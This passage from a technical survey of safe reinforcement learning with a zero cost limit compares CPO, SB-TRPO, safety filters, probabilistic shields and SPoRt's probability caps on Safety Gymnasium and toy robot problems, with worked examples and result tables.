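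When no policy in the trust region satisfies the limit, CPO takes a recovery step, which ignores the reward and lowers the cost as far as the trust region permits. Recovery normally ends once the cost is back below the limit, but with a limit of zero it may never end. A softmax policy always gives some probability to any dangerous action within reach, so its expected cost stays above zero and an exact version of CPO would always be in recovery.

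### How recovery can lock in a poor policy

Wagner and colleagues construct a problem with two decisions in which this goes wrong. A robot outside a storeroom can go in, which earns 1 point, or stay outside, which earns nothing. Once inside, it can move carefully or carelessly, and moving carelessly breaks something at a cost of 1. The best policy always goes in and moves carefully. It earns the full point and never breaks anything, so the robot gives up no reward to be safe.

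Let p be the probability that the robot goes in, and q the probability that it is careless once inside. Ignoring discounting, the expected reward is p and the expected cost is pq. Reducing either probability lowers the cost, and recovery reduces both. Recovery never raises p, because that would raise the cost.

For very small steps, recovery lowers p at a rate of pq(1 − p) and q at a rate of q(1 − q), which keeps p(1 − q)/(1 − p) constant. If p and q both start at 0.5, this quantity is 0.5. As q approaches zero, p/(1 − p) approaches 0.5, so p approaches 1/3. The robot ends up perfectly careful but goes in only a third of the time. If it had started out careless 90% of the time, it would end up going in only 9% of the time.

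A real implementation estimates the cost from a batch of episodes, so it leaves recovery whenever a batch contains no failures. The problem still occurs in practice. Wagner and colleagues compared CPO's updates with the direction that would have increased reward fastest, and the angle between them was mostly around 90 degrees or more, so most of the updates left reward unchanged or reduced it.

### Requiring only part of the possible safety gain

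Their own algorithm, Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation (SB-TRPO), has no separate recovery phase. In its ideal form, each update has three steps:

1. Find the lowest cost that any policy in the trust region achieves, c*ₖ.
2. Set the required reduction to a fraction β of the largest possible one: εₖ = β(J_c(πₖ) − c*ₖ).
3. Among the policies in the trust region with a cost of at most J_c(πₖ) − εₖ, choose the one with the highest reward.

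For example, if the current cost is 0.25, the lowest cost within reach is 0.21, and β is 0.75, the new policy must have a cost of 0.22 or less. With β = 1, the update must reduce cost as much as possible, and the algorithm becomes CPO. With a smaller β, the update can use some of the permitted change to increase reward. In the storeroom, starting from p = q = 0.5, a small update with β below about 0.8 makes the robot both more careful and more likely to go in.

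Wagner and colleagues prove that the ideal algorithm converges to the lowest achievable cost in a finite environment. They also prove, in the same theorem, that if β is below 1, the reward converges to the best reward among the policies with that cost, whatever the starting policy. In the storeroom, the robot would eventually go in every time and always be careful.

The theorem is about a limit that no finite amount of training reaches. The ideal algorithm's trust region uses KL(πₖ ‖ π), which is infinite if the new policy π gives zero probability to any action the old policy πₖ might take. So if the first policy can fail, every later policy can too, although the failure probability approaches zero.

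The practical algorithm also differs from the ideal one. It can't search all the policies in the trust region, so it computes two changes to the network's parameters: Δ_r, which increases the estimated reward as much as the trust region permits, and Δ_c, which reduces the estimated cost as much as possible. It then combines them into

Δ = (1 − μ)Δ_r + μΔ_c,

using the smallest μ that achieves the required reduction. If Δ_r would raise the cost by 0.02, Δ_c would lower it by 0.04, and the requirement is a reduction of 0.03, then μ is (0.02 + 0.03)/(0.02 + 0.04), or about 0.83. Finally, the algorithm shortens the combined step until the new policy is inside the trust region and the estimated cost hasn't risen.

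This mixture is easier to compute than the exact solution but gains less reward. In the storeroom with β = 0.75, the exact solution raises p from the start. The mixture at first lowers p, a little over half as fast as CPO's recovery step, and starts to raise it only when q has fallen to about 0.1 and p to about 0.43. For the practical version, Wagner and colleagues prove only that a small enough step lowers the cost, and that it doesn't lower the reward if the cost-reducing direction doesn't conflict with the reward. Both results assume exact gradients, but the algorithm estimates them from a batch of episodes.

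### Results on Safety Gymnasium

Comparisons at a limit of zero are unusual because Safety Gymnasium is built around cost budgets, as *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. For instance, *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (Simsir, Demiray and Oguz, 2026) gave every constrained method a budget of 25, except one that always uses zero.

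Wagner and colleagues ran SB-TRPO and ten older algorithms on seven tasks, setting the older algorithms' cost limit to zero. Two of the tasks give a simulated hopping or swimming robot a speed limit. In the other five, a simple "Point" robot or a small car drives in circles inside a boundary, pushes a box to a goal, or drives to a goal while avoiding hazards. They used the most difficult level of each navigation task. They trained each algorithm on each task with five random seeds, for 20 million steps per seed. The table gives the safe reward, followed by the measured safety rate, for SB-TRPO and six of the ten older algorithms.

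| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | C-TRPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian | P3O | CUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper Velocity | 860 / 1.0 | 880 / 1.0 | 4.2 / 1.0 | 72 / 0.60 | 510 / 0.58 | 110 / 0.98 | 1,000 / 0.72 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 48 / 0.98 | −3.8 / 0.99 | −18 / 0.97 | 1.3 / 0.33 | 18 / 0.57 | 94 / 0.88 | 34 / 0.90 |
| Car Circle | 7.5 / 0.99 | 0.96 / 0.99 | 0.54 / 0.97 | 11 / 0.81 | 7.5 / 0.86 | 7.1 / 0.94 | 7.1 / 0.75 |
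| Point Push | 0.33 / 0.79 | −1.2 / 0.77 | −1.4 / 0.83 | −0.49 / 0.78 | −0.29 / 0.59 | 0.23 / 0.78 | 0.12 / 0.67 |
| Car Push | 0.38 / 0.71 | −1.3 / 0.93 | −1.2 / 0.88 | −0.19 / 0.89 | −0.13 / 0.65 | 0.29 / 0.76 | −0.01 / 0.47 |
| Point Goal | 1.6 / 0.68 | −1.3 / 0.86 | −2.2 / 0.88 | 0.09 / 0.79 | 1.3 / 0.47 | −0.02 / 0.64 | 0.95 / 0.15 |
| Car Goal | 1.4 / 0.66 | −0.73 / 0.82 | −1.9 / 0.89 | 0.23 / 0.75 | 1.2 / 0.45 | 0.36 / 0.52 | 0.93 / 0.15 |

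The other four algorithms were FOCOPS, RCPO, PCPO and CPPO-PID. On Point Goal, FOCOPS had a safe reward of 2.2, higher than SB-TRPO's, but a safety rate of only 0.34. The other three had safety rates of 0.81 to 0.85 and safe rewards between −1.8 and about zero.

On the three easier tasks, SB-TRPO had safety rates of 0.98 to 1.0 and performed reasonably well. CPO was just as good on Hopper, with no recorded cost, and on Car Circle FOCOPS had a slightly higher safe reward (8.1) with a safety rate of 0.96. On the pushing and goal tasks, SB-TRPO failed in 21% to 34% of episodes. CPO was safer on three of those four tasks, but its reward was negative on all of them. Videos of the trained policies show why. On Car Goal, the CPO car stays away from the area with the goal and the hazards, while the SB-TRPO car steers slowly around the hazards.

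A robot that never moved would probably have done better than CPO on the goal tasks. CPO's Point robot had a negative average reward and a safety rate of 0.86. A motionless robot would earn about zero, because most of the reward is for getting closer to the goal, and it would have a safety rate of 1.0 if no episode starts in contact with a hazard.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Wagner and colleagues chose β = 0.75 after a small search on these benchmarks, but ran the older algorithms with their default settings and changed only the limit. Some of those algorithms might do better with settings chosen for a limit of zero. The results are averages over the last 50 episodes of training, and 50 episodes without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 5.8%. All the policies were Gaussian, so none can completely exclude a dangerous command.

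### A looser limit and a different β

Wagner and colleagues also ran four of the older algorithms with a cost limit of 15. On Swimmer Velocity, all four safety rates fell below 0.01, from between 0.33 and 0.99 at a limit of zero, and safe reward was near zero. Two results on Car Circle don't fit their conclusion that the easier tasks gained hardly any reward from the higher limit. CPO's safe reward rose from 0.96 to 8.3 as its safety rate fell from 0.99 to 0.54, and C-TRPO's safe reward rose from 0.54 to 11 as its safety rate fell from 0.97 to 0.69.

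On Point Goal, the looser limit brought two of the four older algorithms close to SB-TRPO. C-TRPO had a safe reward of 1.2 and a safety rate of 0.66, and RCPO had 1.0 and 0.71, compared with 1.6 and 0.68 for SB-TRPO. CPO's safe reward reached only 0.29, and TRPO-Lagrangian's fell from 0.09 to −0.18. SB-TRPO's average cost was 18, above even the looser limit. So on Point Goal, SB-TRPO's target of zero cost mostly affects how it trains, and the resulting policy is about as safe as one trained with a limit that allows some failures.

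The choice of β affects the final policy in practice, although in theory every β below 1 eventually leads to the same cost and reward. In the experiments, values between 0.6 and 0.9 gave policies along a nearly straight line from more reward to more safety. In a version of SB-TRPO that uses a critic, a second network that predicts future reward or cost, raising β from 0.75 to 0.80 increased the safety rate on Car Goal from 0.40 to 0.62 and reduced the safe reward from 5.9 to 2.3. Choosing β therefore still means choosing how much safety to trade for reward, even with a cost limit of zero.

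### How much of the lost reward is avoidable

In the storeroom, the best policy that never fails earns as much reward as the best unconstrained policy, so the two-thirds of a point that CPO loses comes entirely from its failure to learn the best safe policy.

Nobody knows the best policy that never fails on the Safety Gymnasium tasks, but the Car Circle results allow a rough estimate of how much reward CPO loses by not finding a better safe policy. TRPO-Lagrangian earned the highest average reward there, 13, but often left the permitted area. CPO earned about 1 and SB-TRPO earned 7.5, both with a measured safety rate of 0.99, so around 6.5 points of CPO's loss seems to come from the algorithm rather than the safety constraint. The remaining 5.5 points could be due to the constraint, or SB-TRPO may also have missed a better safe policy.

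Some of it is probably shortfall too. TRPO-Lagrangian's safe reward of 11 at a safety rate of 0.81 is nearly 14 per safe episode, so a policy can circle quickly and stay inside the boundary, at least most of the time. On Swimmer Velocity, P3O earned about 107 per safe episode and SB-TRPO about 49. These figures don't prove this, though, because a policy that is safe in 81% or even 99% of episodes may owe its reward to the risks it takes in the rest, as the robot on the short route did. SB-TRPO's shortfall on the goal tasks is undefined because it fails in a third of episodes.

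With a cost limit of zero, a policy's cost can't show whether it is missing reward, because an idle robot and the best safe policy both have a cost of exactly zero. With a positive limit, unused cost can show this. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu et al., 2026) proves that, with finitely many states and actions, if every reward-maximising policy breaks the limit, the best permitted policy has a cost exactly equal to the limit. If its cost were lower, mixing in a little of the unconstrained best policy would raise its reward without breaking the limit. A policy with a cost of 10 under a limit of 25 is therefore missing some reward.

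Measuring the shortfall requires a problem whose best safe policy can be calculated by other means. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* uses emergency braking for this. Its algorithm broke no constraint from any tested starting state, and its average gap to the calculated optimum was 1.05%. So the shortfall can be small in a simple problem, but this result doesn't show how large it is in cluttered navigation.

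### Why the last failures are the hardest to remove

These algorithms learn what is dangerous from recorded failures. As a policy becomes safer, it produces fewer failures, so the algorithms have less to learn from. The SB-TRPO experiments used 1,000 updates of 20,000 steps each, which is 20 episodes per update if each episode lasts 1,000 steps.

| Failure rate per episode | Share of 20-episode batches with a failure | Failures expected in 1,000 batches |
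|---|---|---|
| 32% | 99.96% | 6,400 |
| 1% | 18% | 200 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 20 |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 2 |
| 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.02 |

If one episode in 10,000 fails, 499 out of 500 updates use a batch with no failures. In those updates, the version of SB-TRPO used for the main results, which has no critic, estimates a cost gradient of zero. This makes μ zero, so the update increases reward without accounting for safety. The final check on the step can't detect an increase in cost either, because the estimated cost of every new policy is zero on a batch without failures.

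Updates like these can undo what the policy had learned. Suppose each one raises the failure rate by 1% because the risky behaviour is slightly more rewarding. The rate then doubles in 70 updates. If it starts at one in 10,000, the chance of any failure occurring in that time is only about 18%. As the rate rises, failures become more frequent and start to push it back down, so it tends to settle at some positive level. Wagner and colleagues saw something like this on Car Circle, where policies that had reached almost zero cost sometimes became unsafe again for a while. They explain that the update has no information about how close a safe policy is to the unsafe region.

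In *Trial without Error* (2017), researchers blocked an agent's catastrophic actions as it learned the video game Pong, and recorded how often it attempted them. After the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and three in ten. The attempts continued even when the agent always chose its most probable action. They became less frequent only when the researchers stopped the training, which suggests that the agent kept forgetting the danger.

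*Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Liu et al., 2021) argues that an agent penalized only after a failure can't stay at zero failures, because the penalties stop when the failures do. In the paper's tests with a cost limit of zero, agents trained with CPO and two Lagrangian methods kept failing at a low rate throughout training.

However, a lack of failures can't be the main explanation for the results on the goal tasks. At a safety rate of 0.68, a batch of 20 episodes contains more than six failures on average. Wagner and colleagues attribute the results to noisy gradient estimates and a cost signal that registers only contact with a hazard, so narrowly missing a hazard counts the same as staying far away. Training time may also play a part. On another task, Point Button, SB-TRPO was still improving after they had extended training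 by 125%.

### Learning from near misses

One remedy, used in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is to store past experience and replay the rare, very costly episodes more often. This slows forgetting, but it can't teach the policy about a type of failure that has never happened.

Ma and colleagues instead score every step for danger, whether or not anything goes wrong. For collisions, their safety index is

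φ = σ + d_minⁿ − dⁿ − kḋ,

where d is the distance to the obstacle, d_min is the smallest safe distance, ḋ is the rate at which the distance is changing, and σ, n and k are constants. Take σ = 0, n = 1, k = 0.5 and a minimum distance of 0.3 metres. A robot 1 metre away and closing in at 1 metre per second has φ = −0.2, which is acceptable. At 2 metres per second it has φ = 0.3, which is too high, although it hasn't hit anything. The training constraint requires φ to stay at or below zero, or to fall at every step if it is already above zero.

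On four navigation tasks, the resulting policies' measured violation rate fell to zero after the early part of training. They earned less total reward than some older methods, whose policies drove straight through the hazards. At a simulated road junction, the cost rate was still about 0.5%, because other cars sometimes hit the learner's car after it had stopped. The index also requires more than a simple record of failures. The designer has to know which distances and speeds matter, the robot has to measure them, and every state has to have an action that satisfies the constraint.

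If even that knowledge is missing, a written description of the safety rule may help. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* uses one, in ordinary language, to supply the information missing from recorded data that contain no unsafe examples.

### What carries over to finetuning

Wagner and colleagues trained all their policies from random initial weights, so their safety rates don't predict what finetuning would achieve. A policy trained from scratch fails often at first, so it has many failures to learn from. A base policy that has already passed a safety test may fail only once in 10,000 episodes when finetuning begins, and then almost every update, even early on, includes no failures and gives the policy no information about safety.

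SB-TRPO's convergence theorem holds for any starting policy, including a pretrained one, and the ideal version of the algorithm never increases the expected cost. If the base policy never fails, the ideal algorithm would keep it that way while improving its reward. The practical algorithm can't guarantee this, because a policy that never fails gives it no failures to learn from, so every update would optimize only for reward.

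CPO's recovery step does less damage to a good base policy, but it doesn't improve the policy either. Suppose the robot outside the storeroom starts with a 50% chance of going in and is careless only 1% of the time. Recovery then lowers its chance of going in only slightly, to 49.7%. Finetuning was meant to raise that chance, but an exact version of CPO would never do so.

To finetune decision-tree policies that rarely fail, *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) calculates where they could fail instead of waiting for failures to occur. Its verifier starts from all the permitted starting states and calculates, step by step, a set that contains every state the policy can reach. If part of this set breaks the safety rule, the method traces that part back to earlier states from which the policy might still avoid the failure. Half of the finetuning episodes then start in those states. The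 verifier checks the new policy, and the cycle repeats.

The experiments used two small control problems. In the first, a car has to build up enough momentum to get out of a valley within 200 steps. In 53 of 60 runs, finetuning turned a policy that had failed verification into one that provably succeeds from every starting position. In the second, a cart has to balance a pole for 200 steps. The average number of steps that the verifier could prove safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7. Without the traced-back states, the same cycle needed ten rounds to match the full method's progress in two. These failures were hard to predict from ordinary test scores. None of the pole-balancing policies with a nearly perfect average reward passed verification for all 200 steps, and the verifier could prove one of them safe for only 27.

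When the verifier finds no violation, it has proved that the policy never fails in the model. None of the Safety Gymnasium results can provide such a proof. But the method needs an exact model of an environment without randomness, and the computation grows with the size of the tree and the number of state variables.

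## Can a safety filter prevent every failure without losing performance?

In theory, a safety filter that blocks all dangerous actions and no others can prevent every failure without making the final policy worse than the best safe one. Engineers can't build such a filter for most robots, so real filters either forbid some safe actions or let some failures through. Filters are still attractive for finetuning a policy that rarely fails, because one that uses a model of the world doesn't need examples of failures to identify dangerous actions.

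### How a filter checks an action

*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) describes a structure that all safety filters share. A monitor checks each action the policy proposes, and an intervention scheme changes the action if necessary. Both rely on a fallback policy whose only purpose is to keep the system safe. If the car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared is travelling at 20 metres per second, a filter lets the driver accelerate briefly when the wall is 40 metres away, but at 25 metres it replaces any proposed action with full braking.

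A shield is a filter built on a finite model. Engineers list the model's states and actions, remove the actions that could lead out of Ω*, and give the policy a table of the remaining actions. Ω* is the largest set of states from which the system can stay safe forever. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) built a shield for a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 states. They kept the model manageable by leaving out the coins, which affect the reward but not whether a ghost catches the player.

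For continuous systems, a reachability-based filter calculates a safety value V(s). This is the smallest safety margin the system will ever have if the controller does its best and disturbances do their worst:

V(s) = min{g(s), max_a min_d V(s′)}.

Here g(s) is the current margin (negative in a failure state), d is the disturbance, and s′ is the next state. A state is in Ω* if V(s) is at least zero. The filter accepts any action that keeps V at or above zero under the worst disturbance, and otherwise switches to the safest action. If the policy keeps choosing actions that could take the robot out of Ω*, the robot can jerk back and forth at the boundary.

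A control barrier function gives smoother corrections. It is a function h that is positive inside a safe set and zero at its edge, and the filter limits how fast h can fall:

dh/dt ≥ −αh.

The filter picks the action closest to the policy's proposal among those that satisfy this limit. For the car, h = 16x − v² works, where x is the distance to the wall and v is the speed. With α = 1 per second, a car travelling at 20 metres per second, 40 metres from the wall, must brake by at least 2 metres per second squared, although it could still safely accelerate. With α = 2 per second, it may accelerate by up to 4 metres per second squared. It is hard to find a valid h for complex robots, and Ganai and colleagues add that the resulting safe sets tend to be smaller than necessary.

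Predictive filters instead simulate the future. The simplest version simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and allows the action if the simulated run reaches a known safe state without a failure. Otherwise, the system follows the fallback policy, which the filter already checked at the previous step, so the system always has a verified way to reach safety. Other versions adjust the proposed command. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) describes one for race cars.

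### Why a perfect filter doesn't limit what training can achieve

Oh and colleagues call a filter φ perfect if it meets two conditions in every state of Ω*. Its output φ(s, a) is always a safe action, and it leaves every action that is already safe unchanged. They assume that a perfect filter exists, that every episode starts in Ω*, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time. If the same filter is active in training and in use, they prove three results:

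1. Every training episode stays in Ω*, whatever the policy proposes.
2. A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems with fixed rules and bounded rewards also converges with the filter on.
3. If the trained policy comes within ε of the best possible reward in the filtered environment, then the policy and filter together come within ε of the best never-failing policy.

The first result follows directly from the definition. The second holds because the learner can treat the filter as part of the environment. The filtered environment still has fixed rules and bounded rewards, so the usual convergence proofs apply as long as the learner still explores enough. Those proofs cover idealised methods such as Q-learning with a table of values, and don't show that a large neural network will find the best policy.

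The third result takes a little more work. The best achievable value in the filtered environment satisfies

V(s) = max_a {r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)]},

where s′ is the state that follows φ(s, a). As a runs through all actions, φ(s, a) runs through exactly the safe ones, because the filter never outputs an unsafe action and every safe action passes through unchanged. Maximising over all proposals is therefore the same as maximising over the safe actions without a filter, which gives the equation for the best never-failing policy. Since γ is below 1, the equation has only one bounded solution, so both problems have the same best value.

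A softmax or Gaussian policy never gives a dangerous action a probability of exactly zero, so the network can still output one. The filter prevents the robot from ever carrying it out.

"No loss" here means no loss compared with the best safe policy, so even with a perfect filter, the safety constraint can lower performance, as it does by 0.15 in the two-route example.

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested several controllers on a problem simple enough to solve exactly, so the reward lost to the safety constraint can be separated from the reward lost to imperfect learning. An object on a line must stay between −1 and 1, but earns more reward the closer it gets to −2 or 2. The best safe controller scored −219.37. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, scored −219.40 when trained through an exact filter, only 0.03 lower. A policy that failed in every episode scored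 −187.46, so the constraint lowers the best possible score by at least 31.9.

### The experiment on Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested their theory on Safety Gymnasium's simulated car. In the Goal task, the car drives to a fixed goal inside a square wall while avoiding four fixed pillars. In the Circle task, it follows a circle as fast as it can without crossing the wall. They trained the car with soft actor-critic (SAC), another standard algorithm, under each of two filters. The baselines were CPO and SAC without a filter, where each violation ended the episode. They ran each method with five random seeds, and the main comparison used 100,000 training steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

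Both filters used neural networks trained beforehand to keep the car safe. The value-based filter relied on a network's estimate of the safety value. The rollout-based filter simulated up to 100 steps, starting with the proposed action and then following the fallback policy. It allowed the action only if the car came almost to a stop without a violation. During training, the rollout-based filter had no violations on either task. The value-based filter had some, but fewer than either baseline.

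The filters fail differently when a network is wrong. If the value network overestimates how safe a state is, its filter allows a dangerous action. If the rollout filter's fallback policy is poor, the simulated car crashes or fails to stop in time, and the filter rejects the action, so errors tend to make this filter stricter rather than less safe. That depends on two conditions that don't hold on a real road: the filter's simulator is also the world in which the car drives, so its predictions are correct, and the walls and pillars can't move, so a stopped car stays safe.

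The filtered policies earned as much reward as the baselines, or more. On Circle, SAC learned faster and reached a higher final return with the rollout-based filter than without a filter, possibly because the car spent less time on unsafe exploration. CPO learned much more slowly. With extra training it caught up on Goal, but stayed below the rollout-based filter on Circle.

These results fit the theorem but don't show that safety came without a loss of performance. The unfiltered SAC policy also had an incentive to avoid violations, because they ended the episode and lost it future reward, so its return isn't the highest an unconstrained policy could achieve. The rollout-based filter also rejects some safe actions when its fallback policy can't stop the car within 100 steps. The zero violations aren't directly comparable with SB-TRPO's safety rate of 0.66 on Car Goal, because Wagner and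 colleagues used the hardest version of that task and didn't give their algorithm a simulator to check actions in advance.

### Filters that forbid too much

A filter can prevent every failure and still make a robot useless. Hsu and colleagues describe prototype self-driving cars that took the off-ramp because they couldn't find a safe way to merge onto a moderately busy highway. If a filter blocks some safe actions, training can find only the best policy that the filter allows. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) therefore compares filters by the set of states in which they don't override the policy.

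Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much a restrictive filter can reduce performance. A simulated quadrotor had to follow a vertical loop whose top was half a metre above a ceiling it was not allowed to cross. Their filter simulates a fallback policy that must bring the quadrotor into a small region where a simple controller provably keeps it safe.

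The quadrotor could recover from 60% of the relevant states with a fallback policy designed by hand, and from 84% with one trained for the purpose. Its position error fell from 1.34 metres to 0.59 metres with the trained policy. Part of the remaining error is unavoidable, because no safe policy can follow the top of the loop. Both versions were safe in all 10,000 test episodes. The trained fallback policy needs no safety proof of its own, because the filter simulates it before relying on it.

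The proof that this filter is safe assumes known dynamics without random disturbances. In a simpler lane-keeping problem, the researchers could also compare the filter's safe set with Ω*. With a longer simulation horizon, the safe set covered 98% of Ω* on the slice they examined.

### Filters with wrong or learned models

A filter protects the system only as well as its model describes the world. If the model overestimates the car's brakes, the filter will start braking too late, and if it allows for weak brakes, the filter will intervene earlier than necessary when they work well. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that a filter needs recent measurements with justified error bounds, has to finish its calculations before the next command is due, and needs a fallback in case the calculations fail. If the car is heading for the wall at 20 metres per second, it is 2 metres closer than a measurement from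 a tenth of a second ago shows.

Learned filters can work without a model, but they don't guarantee safety. Zhang and colleagues trained one for a simulated humanoid with 29 joints that had to walk without entering protected areas. The robot stayed out in all but two of 4,096 episodes (99.95%) and kept 97% of the return of an unfiltered policy, which stayed out in only 80%. Two failures in that many episodes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.15%. Every episode started with the robot standing still outside the protected areas, so it could have stayed safe by not moving.

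In a harder test, the robot was pushed at the start of each episode, and the safety rate fell to 85%. Some pushes may leave no safe action. Oh and colleagues exclude this case by assuming a start in Ω*. When no action is safe, Zhang and colleagues' filter is meant to choose the action with the least predicted harm. They train the filter to change the proposed action as little as possible, with a penalty on predicted harm, so it is still difficult to choose a large enough penalty. On the line problem, reducing the maximum penalty to a quarter of its original value cut the safety rate from 100% to 0.01%.

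Opponents make the task harder still. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) extend the theorem to games between two robots. If both robots use perfect filters and have reached an equilibrium, neither can do better by switching to another safe policy. The researchers also trained a filter against a simulated adversary for a game in which four-legged robots race past each other to a line. Their robot was safe in 90% of episodes when both players had the same task, and in 88% when one attacked and the other defended. How far the theorem holds for imperfect filters is an open question.

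Other methods learn to estimate the risk. The guarantee in *ProSh* (2025) depends on how accurate that estimate is. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether a whole sequence of actions will finish safely, and its agents trained considerably more safely than agents whose shield checks single steps. But learned filters aren't always better than constrained training. Sauer (2025) compared the two in *Classification and Analysis of Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* and found that either can work, depending on the task and the environment. Training settings also had a large effect on the results.

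### Policies that depend on the filter

If a filter replaces "drive into the wall" with "brake", the policy earns the same reward for proposing either action, so training gives it no reason to prefer braking. When Yun and colleagues removed the filter from a quadrotor policy trained with it, the safety rate fell from 100% to 0%. The results of a safety test with the filter on therefore apply only to the policy and filter together, and a sensor fault that disables the filter can make the system unsafe.

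*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) distinguishes two ways to set up training. If the filter is treated as part of the environment, the network learns an unsafe policy that works well with the filter. If the filter is treated as part of the policy, training searches directly among safe policies. In both cases, the robot needs the filter during deployment.

A small penalty for each correction can make the policy less dependent on the filter. With a perfect filter, the penalty doesn't change the best behaviour, because the policy can always avoid it by proposing the corrected action itself. But the policy doesn't learn how to recover from states that the filter prevents it from reaching.

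A policy that gets a safety filter only after training keeps proposing actions that the filter blocks, and it has never learned what to do instead.

| Experiment | Policy trained with the filter | Policy trained without it, filter added in use |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor loop (Yun and colleagues) | 100% safe | 100% safe, tracking 41–45% worse |
| Car Circle (Zhang and colleagues) | 100% safe, return 19.2 | 98.4% safe, return 9.0 |
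| Robot game with equal tasks (Wu and colleagues) | 90% safe, wins 77% of games | 84–92% safe, wins 41–54% of games |

For finetuning, this suggests applying the filter to the base policy before training and keeping it on during training. If the filter is valid, every intermediate policy is also safe.

*Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) bounds how much return a finished policy can lose when someone adds a filter without retraining. The bound has the same form as the error term in CPO's cost bound, √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)², but here ε is the largest difference that a single action can make to the policy's expected return, and δ is the largest KL divergence between the filtered and original policies in any state. This bound is just as loose. If the filter masks actions with a total probability of 1%, δ is already about 0.01. If it moves all of a Gaussian policy's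 unsafe commands to one boundary value, δ is infinite and the formula gives no bound.

### Dangers that are hard to describe as states

A filter protects only against the failures its designers define. Zhang and colleagues wanted to protect people near their humanoid, so they didn't count a fall as a failure. After a hard push, the robot gives up its balance and falls away from the protected area. A filter meant to protect the robot would need a different definition of failure.

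Some rules depend on what happened earlier, such as the ManiGuard rule that the arm must close a jar before lifting it. Engineers can handle these rules by recording the relevant history in the state, in this case whether the jar is closed. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe the general method, which combines the model with a small automaton that tracks the rule.

Conversation is harder to filter because the harm may depend on what a person does with the answer. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) gives the example of an AI system that should change its advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl, since the person might later use one that isn't. It proposes applying filters to the representations an AI system learns from interacting with people. Such a filter would have to predict how people respond, and engineers have no equation for that like the ones they use for a braking car.

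### Shields that allow a small risk

If no policy can be perfectly safe, no filter can prevent every failure. Probabilistic shields allow some risk instead. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) calculated the risks of critical decisions in advance and used them to restrict the learner. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that this method has no formal guarantee and can break the safety limit in practice.

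Their own shield gives each episode a risk budget p, the largest failure probability the designer will accept. At each step, the learner chooses an action and assigns a new budget to each possible next state. The average of the new budgets, weighted by how likely each state is, can't exceed the current budget. Each state's budget must also be at least the lowest failure probability that any policy could achieve from that state.

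Suppose the remaining risk budget is 0.01, and an action is equally likely to lead to a state with an unavoidable risk of 0.015 or to one with no unavoidable risk. The average risk is 0.0075, so the shield allows the action. The learner can assign a budget of 0.015 to the first state and 0.005 to the second, where it may take a small risk to earn more reward.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the learner tries, even during training, fails with probability at most p if the model's probabilities are correct for everything that affects safety. With p = 0.01, a training run of 1,000 episodes could still include ten failures on average. In their experiments, p was between 0.001 and 0.05.

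With p = 0, the method becomes almost the same as a classical shield, but it loses two advantages. The proof that small errors in the calculated risks reduce reward only slightly requires Slater's condition, which fails when p is zero. The method also uses risk estimates that may be slightly too high. That does little harm when p is 0.01, but with p = 0 engineers have to know exactly which risks are zero. In the two-route example, estimating the long route's risk at one in a billion instead of zero would leave the robot with no permitted route. The elimination procedure can identify the zero risks because it uses only information about which events are possible.

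## How far can finetuning move a policy that is already safe?

A safety filter has to check every action for as long as the robot runs, and it usually needs a model of the robot's surroundings. Another approach is to start from a base policy that is already safe and limit how much finetuning can change it. SPoRt (2025) limits how much more likely any action can become. SafeAdapt (2026) limits how far each network weight (a number that training adjusts) can move.

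### Capping the probability of every action

Cloete and colleagues designed SPoRt to begin with a test of the base policy π₀, which gives an upper bound ε on its failure probability per episode. Finetuning may then change the policy as long as no action in any state becomes more than α times as likely as before:

π(a | s) ≤ α π₀(a | s) for every state s and action a.

With α = 1, finetuning cannot change the policy. With α = 1.12, it can raise an action's probability from 0.5 to at most 0.56.

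The cap on single actions also limits the probability of whole episodes. To find the probability of one particular course of events, multiply the probability of its starting state by two factors for each step: the policy's probability of the action, and the environment's probability of the state that follows. Finetuning changes only the policy's factors, and each can grow by at most α. Over T steps, any course of events therefore becomes at most α^T times as likely. Adding up all those that end in failure gives

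failure probability after finetuning ≤ ε α^T.

The bound holds simultaneously for every policy within the cap, so one test of the base policy covers all the checkpoints from a training run. Choosing the best one needs no statistical correction.

A limit on KL divergence, like the one in CPO, gives much weaker protection. Raising a dangerous action's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand adds only about 0.006 nats, so a trust region of 0.01 permits that increase in a single update.

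In the experiment by Cloete and colleagues, ε was 0.009 and T was 21.

| Cap α | α²¹ | Bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1 | 0.9% |
| 1.05 | 2.8 | 2.5% |
| 1.12 | 10.8 | 9.7% |
| 1.20 | 46 | 41% |
| 1.25 | 108 | 98% |

Longer episodes allow the policy to change even less. With 1,000 steps, α would have to be about 1.0024 to keep the multiplier at 10.8, so an action's probability could rise only from 0.5 to 0.5012.

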